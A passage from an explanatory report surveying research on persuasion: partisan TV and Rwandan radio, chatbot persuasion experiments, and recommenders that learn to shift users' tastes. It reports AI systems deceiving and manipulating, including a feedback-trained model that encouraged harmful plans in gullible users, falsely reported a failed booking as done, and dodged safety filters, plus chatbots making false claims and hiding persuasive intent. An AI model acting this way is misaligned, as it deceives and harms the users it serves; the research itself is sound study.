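A swing here is the Republican share when the channel picks the slant that most helps Republicans, minus the share when it picks the slant that most helps Democrats. The effects grow because Fox's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008 and its coverage moved to the right. Yurukoglu told the AEA, which published the study, in an interview that the effect of removing a channel, up to 6 or 7 points in later years, was "larger than we expected".

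The figures for 2004 and 2008 are much less reliable than the effect of the channel number. Differences in channel number changed viewing by a few minutes a week, while removing Fox would take away about an hour. Multiplying 0.12 points per minute by 60 minutes gives 7.2 points, close to the model's 6.34, so the large estimate depends on extrapolating from a small measured difference to one more than twenty times as large. Scaling the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of 0.3 to 15 points.

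The channel number mainly affects casual viewers, since loyal ones will find Fox wherever it is. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that casual viewers have weaker political attachments and are easier to persuade. Their model is meant to allow for such differences, but it assumes that nobody reacts against a slanted channel and that changes in people's politics do not fade on their own. For the swings in the last two columns, it also assumes that the other channels would not respond, and in the last column that no other news source would.

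The model also suggests that competition for an audience limits the influence of slanted sources. In 2008, Fox was already slightly further right than the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes. Moving further right would have driven away so many liberal viewers that the stronger message could not have made up for the loss. A more centrist Fox would have gained about 35 minutes of viewing per person per week but persuaded fewer people to vote Republican. An AI that selects news faces the same trade-off if its users can easily leave.

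### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on 763 regular Fox viewers. According to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine, the participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, rarely watched CNN, and were 92% Republican. In September 2020, the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and left the other 459 alone. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, which comes to about 25 hours over the month.

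The paid viewers learned things about current events that they had not picked up from Fox, and their political attitudes became more moderate. Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the effect to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this means networks choose what to report according to whether it helps their side. A channel can therefore mislead its viewers without saying anything false, and an AI that selects true stories could do the same.

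Broockman told The College Fix, a news site, that participants went back to watching Fox and to their earlier beliefs once the payments stopped. They had watched Fox for years and different news for only a month. Their new beliefs may have faded on their own, or watching Fox again may have reversed them.

The experiment probably overstates the effect CNN would have on viewers who came across it on their own, because the researchers regularly quizzed the paid group on what they had watched. But it may understate the effect of replacing Fox entirely, because the researchers did not tell participants to stop watching Fox, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction.

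### Radio in Rwanda, 1994

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates that the broadcasts caused about 51,000 people to take part in the violence, or 10% of all participants.

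Hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby, and Yanagizawa-Drott used this chance variation to isolate the station's effect. Participation was 12% to 13% higher for each standard deviation of additional radio coverage. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, had no such effect, so radio access alone does not explain the result.

Much of RTLM's influence spread beyond the people who could hear it. Of the estimated 22,000 people who joined organized militia violence because of the station, about 16,000 did so because neighboring villages had reception. This fits interviews in which perpetrators said local leaders heard the broadcasts and then recruited people face to face.

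The estimate relies on the number of people prosecuted in each village, which may differ from the number who took part. It also assumes that the hills did not affect violence in other ways, such as by making some villages harder for militias to reach. Yanagizawa-Drott ran many checks for both problems, but no statistical test can rule them out completely.

Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, disputes how much radio can explain. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), which discusses a draft of the study, quotes his argument that the messages mattered only within "a broader context of violence". It points out that the radio estimate cannot disprove this, and the two views are compatible. All the villages compared were in a country whose government was already organizing massacres, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 90%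 of participants would have taken part without the station.

Besides persuading listeners, RTLM showed them that the government wanted them to kill and would not punish them for it. Neither a station nor an AI could have made that believable without the backing of those in power.

### Time, rival sources and neighbors

Years of exposure probably help explain why Fox changed votes while the Facebook feed experiments found no clear effect on them. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign that Fox's effect had faded four years after the 2000 election. But the towns had the channel throughout, so this does not show that the effect would last if the broadcasts stopped, and the CNN experiment suggests that it might not. A broadcaster does not always need years to have an effect, since RTLM began broadcasting only nine months before the genocide.

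A shortage of other sources seems to matter in both countries. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. In the United States, Fox's effect was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller for every ten additional channels on the local cable system, perhaps because viewers saw more balanced coverage or just watched less Fox. Viewers can also create the shortage by choice. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media is powerful partly because its audience does not want to watch anything else.

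Both channels also reached whole communities, so a comparison between towns includes the effect of viewers talking to their neighbors, which the feed experiments missed because their volunteers were scattered. Comparing towns is therefore a better way than those experiments to estimate a channel's effect on an election, but it can overstate the effect on each viewer. If Fox viewers persuaded people who never watched, the channel converted fewer of its own viewers than the persuasion rates of 3% to 28% suggest.

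## Persuasion by chatbots in conversation

A chatbot can reply to a person who disagrees, unlike a television channel, which shows every viewer the same program. It also has the person's attention for as long as they keep typing. In experiments, conversations of about ten minutes have moved people's opinions on policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their preference between presidential candidates by 2 to 4 points. Conversations have also led people to sign petitions and give money. But most of the change in opinion fades within months, and nearly all the participants were paid volunteers.

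### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. They could leave with their full fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

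On average across the versions the researchers tested, the conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The points measure how strongly people agreed, not the share who changed sides.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what made some more persuasive than others:

| Change to the chatbot | Points added to the average shift |
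|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model that selects each reply, added to an open model | 2.3 |
| A second model that selects each reply, added to a commercial model | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

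The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them comes from post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among the commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion, perhaps because each company does its post-training differently.

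The second model in the table was trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group without a large budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference.

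Personal data added little, as in the earlier test of tailored messages from GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it, including training models on people's stated opinions and nine facts such as age and party. None added more than 1 point. A chatbot can already respond to whatever the person writes, so a profile may add little.

The instruction to use facts worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. It led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all the versions tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately, but it held whether the extra claims came from a different model, different training or different instructions.

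When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. They estimate that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

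The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may instead be a by-product of making so many claims. But the people in the conversation are unlikely to correct it. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt that it had "lied or made things up".

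### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Voters tend to have firmer opinions about well-known candidates than about individual policies, so candidates are a harder test of persuasion. Hause Lin and colleagues ran such a test before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

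Each chatbot had more influence on people who opposed the candidate it promoted. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political ads researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, though a six-minute conversation takes much longer than an ad.

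Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they had liked less. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. As with biased search results, people changed their preferences more when the choice was less familiar than a presidential race.

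In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stay factual. Facts and evidence were again among the best predictors of persuasion, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

The average shift on a preference scale does not measure how many votes changed. Suppose 100 Trump voters each rate Harris 10 out of 100. If a chatbot raises every rating to 13.9, the average shift is 3.9 points, but all of them still vote for Trump. If it instead raises four of the ratings to 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is 3.6 points and Harris gains four votes.

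### Conspiracy theories

A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand led researchers to take conversation seriously as a way to change minds. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it, and a chatbot then argued against their reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, whereas most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had only modest effects.

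The same researchers have since replicated the result and tested what causes it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments with 2,193 American believers, whose confidence in their theory initially averaged about 81 out of 100. Confidence fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and by 14.6 points in the second, which used the newer model GPT-5.2. In the second experiment's control group, who chatted about an unrelated topic, it fell by 1.4 points. Of the people in the second experiment who started on the believing side of the scale, 23% ended on the other side after discussing their theory, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

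In the first experiment, the researchers also changed one feature of the conversation at a time. When the chatbot could not use evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Every other version did about as well as the original, including one that told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points), one that presented the conversation as a debate (11.9) and one with replies half as long (13.8). These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so some of the features may matter a little.

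Even among people who called their conspiracy theory very important to how they saw the world, confidence in it fell by 8 points across the versions that used evidence, more than the chatbots moved voters between Harris and Trump. This may be because a conspiracy theory makes factual claims that evidence can contradict, whereas a preference for a candidate also depends on values and party loyalty.

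The method can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that other experiments have used AI to do this.

### Conversation compared with written text

If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, a well-written page might persuade people nearly as well. The evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model (about 10 points compared with 7). For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

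Other comparisons have found a smaller advantage or none. Costello and colleagues estimate that a single message responding to a person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory had 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally targeted messages on controversial American issues were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

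*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which prevents several cancers, or the parents were unsure whether the children had. Some parents talked with GPT-4o, which had been given their main reason for not vaccinating, and others read government health materials, in both cases for at least three minutes. The materials raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations and the chatbot raised it by 0.48. A version of the chatbot that wrote short, conversational replies raised it by 0.33.

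These studies covered different topics, and their written alternatives also differed in quality. The leaflets were about 600 words long, and the message about conspiracy theories addressed each person's own reasons for believing them, while the 2025 study gave everyone the same 200-word message. A conversation of seven exchanges contains far more text than that, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information rather than the exchange itself.

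### Chatbots against human persuaders

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants discussed policy issues by text with either an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. The human persuaders were ordinary survey participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

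| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

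The AI's lead seems to come from how fast it can write. It sent an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result does not show which matters more.

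This advantage may be specific to text. The canvassers normally talk to people but had to type to strangers, without the voice and physical presence they rely on. People also listen to friends and doctors for reasons that have little to do with how many facts they can supply.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In their 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation with an AI therefore seems to leave a small but lasting change. These experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would increase that change.

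### From opinions to actions

The petition experiments that found no link between changing attitudes and getting signatures used eight real British campaigns, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as signing only if they completed the petition on a separate website, which required them to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization. In the first experiment, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. They also made people 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organization behind the petition rather than switch it to another charity.

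Facts helped change opinions but were less useful for getting signatures. Of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment, relying on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign (16.2 points). A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including asking people to plan when they would act, did best at getting signatures (23.7 points). Across the versions in the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.87) but not with whether they signed (−0.15).

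Facts can still prompt action when they concern the action itself. In their comparison of chatbots with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Canvassers whose company had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

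In the experiment with sponsored eBooks, Salvi and colleagues also tested how much participants valued the book they had chosen by offering to swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between those who had used a search page and those whom a chatbot had persuaded. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched to the money. Most of the others stood by their decision, but this was not a demanding test, because most participants already preferred a dollar to the book.

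Google DeepMind compared several kinds of action in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards with arguments for one side. The actions involved invented charities, funds and products, but participants believed they were real until the end.

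The results depended on the subject. On public policy, the AI was better than the cards at getting people to sign a petition, but not at getting them to give up part of their bonus for a cause. On investments, it was better at getting people to put money into their chosen strategy, but not at getting them to ask for a meeting with an adviser. On health, it had no reliable advantage for either action. In the policy conversations, a version told to use tactics such as guilt and fear used them in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for a version without those instructions, but it was no more effective. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so generalizing from British and American volunteers is risky.

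The vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues was the only experiment that measured an important action outside the survey. Neither the chatbots nor the leaflets increased the number of parents who later said their child had received the vaccine. By 45 days, the chatbots' effect on intentions had disappeared, while the leaflets still had a modest one. A longer trial could find a difference in vaccinations, since some parents may not yet have arranged an appointment. Together, these studies suggest that a chatbot has most influence over small actions that people can take right after talking to it, though none of them measured whether people voted.

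### Outside a paid study

All these experiments paid people to take part. Many participants talked for longer than they had to, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to do a survey. Outside such surveys, most people ignore an invitation to talk to a persuasive chatbot, as nearly everyone who saw the $1 offer on Meta's platforms did. Even with payment, about 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot in the vaccination trial started that part of the survey but did not finish it, compared with 3% of the other parents.

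The chatbots also argued unopposed, whereas a voter in a campaign hears from both sides. Two equally persuasive chatbots arguing for opposite sides might largely cancel each other out, much as the effect of biased search results disappeared when the results alternated between candidates. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few AI companies, those companies could decide which positions their models will argue for.

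Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made the measured effects too small, if people were on their guard, or too large, if they tried to be cooperative. In the conspiracy experiments, a warning made no detectable difference. A warning would probably matter more in ordinary life, where people who expect an attempt to persuade them can decline to start the conversation.

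Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to a general-purpose assistant every week, sometimes about politics, so such an assistant does not have to recruit anyone. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use AI to research products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. These are self-reports, and some participants may have done the same thing without the advice.

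People who ask for advice have usually chosen the subject, which limits what an assistant can steer them toward without being obvious. The book experiment gives some idea of how much influence a chatbot loses by staying unnoticed. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2% without that instruction. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, hiding the persuasion cut its effect by about half. The share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. Labeling the books as sponsored reduced sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

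An assistant can also influence people without trying to persuade them. *Tailored to you* cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI models give more flattering advice than people do, and that such advice can make users less willing to act in ways that help others. This flattery mostly reinforces what people already think, so across millions of users it would push people in many different directions.

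## Recommenders that learn to change their users

Researchers told the chatbots in the persuasion experiments to change people's opinions. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a recommender system could learn to change people without being told to. A system rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, can increase its reward by finding what people already like, but also by changing them so that they click more. Simulated systems have learned to do this in environments where it increased their reward. Nobody has shown a real platform's algorithm doing it, although a 2026 study of X found that the feed favored posts that clashed with users' values, apparently because such posts draw replies.

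### How changing a user can pay

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) set out the argument as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made over time. At each step the system has a state, which is its record of the user's recent clicks. It takes an action by recommending something, receives a reward if the user clicks, and moves to a new state. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, searches for the way of choosing actions that earns the most in total:

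r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. When γ = 0, the system optimizes only for the next click.

The user's tastes are a second state, hidden from the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the photos. Their records are identical, but only the first student is likely to click on an article about national politics. Tastes therefore affect future clicks, and recommendations can affect tastes. The system can exploit this without a concept of persuasion if it learns that some sequences of recommendations get more clicks than others.

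Suppose a site offers local news and political commentary. A new user clicks on local news 50% of the time and on commentary 30% of the time. Each commentary recommendation raises the chance that the user clicks on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 80%, while local news recommendations don't change the user's tastes.

| Expected clicks | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th to 10th, each | Total |
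|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always local news | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Always commentary | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 6.5 |

A short-horizon system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and recommends local news. The user's tastes stay the same, so it makes the same choice every time. A system that plans ten steps ahead recommends commentary throughout. It gets fewer clicks than the short-horizon system on the first two recommendations, draws level after five and finishes 1.5 clicks ahead. By then, the user prefers commentary. If the recommendations continue indefinitely, this strategy yields more discounted clicks than recommending local news whenever γ is above about 0.71.

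The result holds only if exposure changes tastes and the new tastes produce more clicks than the old ones. If commentary could never get above 45%, even the long-horizon system would keep recommending local news. A short-horizon system can also change tastes. If the user had started at 51% for commentary, it would have recommended commentary from the beginning and raised the figure to 80% as a side effect.

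If Russell is right, a system might learn to use a platform's performative power without anyone at the company deciding to.

### Simulated recommenders

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that other parts of the training process can undo the protection of keeping a system's horizon short. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, because their tastes have changed or because the less predictable users have left.

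Krueger and colleagues tested whether agents with short-term objectives would learn to improve their own future rounds, using a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 points more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by 1 point. An agent that considers only the current round should defect, and ordinary short-horizon algorithms almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent's objective was still short-term, but the selection favored agents whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores. A company that tries several short-horizon algorithms and keeps the one with the most engagement after some months could be selecting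 in much the same way.

In a toy news recommender, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. In most runs, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues had programmed the users to become more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, so the simulation is not evidence that real readers do. The researchers also tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news recommender.

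Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chooses 30 times among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. They trained it on five simulated users, including a strong left-winger who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance.

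The system learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended mostly centrist articles to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not change.

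A much simpler policy earned about as many clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. But the result also means that, in this simulation, a company could give up the manipulation without losing many clicks, if it could detect the manipulation.

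The assumption that opposing views backfire is doubtful as a general rule, since Fox News viewers became more moderate when researchers paid them to watch CNN. The strategy might therefore fail with real people, though a system that learns by trial and error could find another that works.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check a recommender before release. A company would use records of past behavior to train a model of how users' tastes change, and then simulate how they would change under the new recommender. For comparison, the researchers also simulate users who receive random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally. They can then train a recommender with a penalty for choosing items that users would not have valued with their original or naturally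 changed tastes. Over ten recommendations to simulated users, the results were:

| Value of the items users chose | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By naturally changed tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a business that depends on engagement might disagree. Engagement was only 8% lower than with the short-horizon system.

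Carroll and colleagues built their environment so that a recommender does better by shifting users' tastes, and they note that real settings may differ. Their penalty on such shifts would also discourage some changes that people welcome, such as coming to love a kind of music they had never heard.

### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has a similar incentive, because it can earn a good rating by being helpful or by telling people what they want to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When users wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to say a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed,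 because the user could not see the error.

In these first tests, all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then limited this to a small share of users in the therapy conversations. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because their background information hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Real users might not give such clear clues.

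An average over all users could easily hide this kind of influence. If a chatbot made a harmful choice 20 percentage points more likely among 2% of its users, the average effect would be only 0.4 points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the problem. Mixing safety examples into training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

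Other language models simulated all the users, so the experiment does not show how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. But real users' ratings can push a model in this direction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

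### Tests on YouTube

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube and Meta have done notable work on recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. The long-horizon systems in Russell's argument are therefore real, but it is harder to establish whether they change their users.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website that imitated YouTube. The researchers manipulated the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics blame for polarization. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarize people's attitudes.

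Participants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the result is good evidence against rapid radicalization but provides little evidence about the effects of years of viewing. The researchers also set the slant of the recommendations, so they did not test a system that learns which videos will change a particular person.

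Other researchers use bots to find out what YouTube recommends. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots replay real users' viewing histories and then follow only the recommendations. On average, the bots then watched less partisan content than the real users did, especially when those users had been watching a lot of it. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites another study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

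These studies suggest that people's own choices explain most extreme viewing on YouTube. Bots have no opinions to change, though, so they can show what the algorithm recommends but not how its recommendations change people. If years of recommendations had shaped what people choose, that influence would look like user choice in this kind of study.

### The feed that learned from arguments

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) reports a problem with engagement that does not require a long horizon. (The first author is Ziv Epstein, not Robert Epstein of the search experiments.) In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that recorded their algorithmic and chronological feeds. They also completed a standard survey of 19 personal values, and the researchers measured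 how strongly posts expressed each value.

The accounts people followed generally reflected their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values. The researchers trace this to replies. People most often responded with likes and engaged with many posts that fit their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes. Someone who argued with a post would therefore tend to get more posts like it.

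*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' account in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more strongly to the posts they reply to. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content. The algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. This pattern could explain part of the gap.

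The study did not assign participants to reply more or less, so it cannot prove that their replies caused the change in their feeds. X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been leading people to see more of the same content. He wrote that this was "no longer true", because a month earlier X had given replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, which cut such content by an "order of magnitude". Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes his post, but its reporter writes that their own feed "suggests otherwise".

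The study supports a weaker claim than Russell's, because a system that only predicts the next reply would produce the same pattern, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's values changed. They found that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they care about. Similarly, in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people arranged their feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with X's. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would prioritize.

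### From one user's clicks to other people's feeds

When a platform ranks posts by popularity, each person's clicks affect what others see. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this feedback loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, using simulations and experiments with hundreds of people who read ranked lists of news articles. In their model, a click adds 1 point to an article's popularity. Users can also highlight an article, which represents liking or sharing it, and the platform can add up to 100 extra points for each highlight.

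People with more extreme views highlighted articles more often. If highlights count heavily in the ranking, the articles these people choose rise, and moderate users then click on them because they are near the top. When the platform also gave the left, center and right separate rankings, the left and right moved further apart in what they read.

What people read can therefore become more extreme without any change in their tastes. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks, so they do not know whether anyone's opinions changed. Their human experiment also introduced the highlight reward and the separate rankings together, and only the simulations tested them one at a time.

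### How ranking changes what authors write

Ranking can also influence people by changing what others post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, that people who post learn what spreads, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone.

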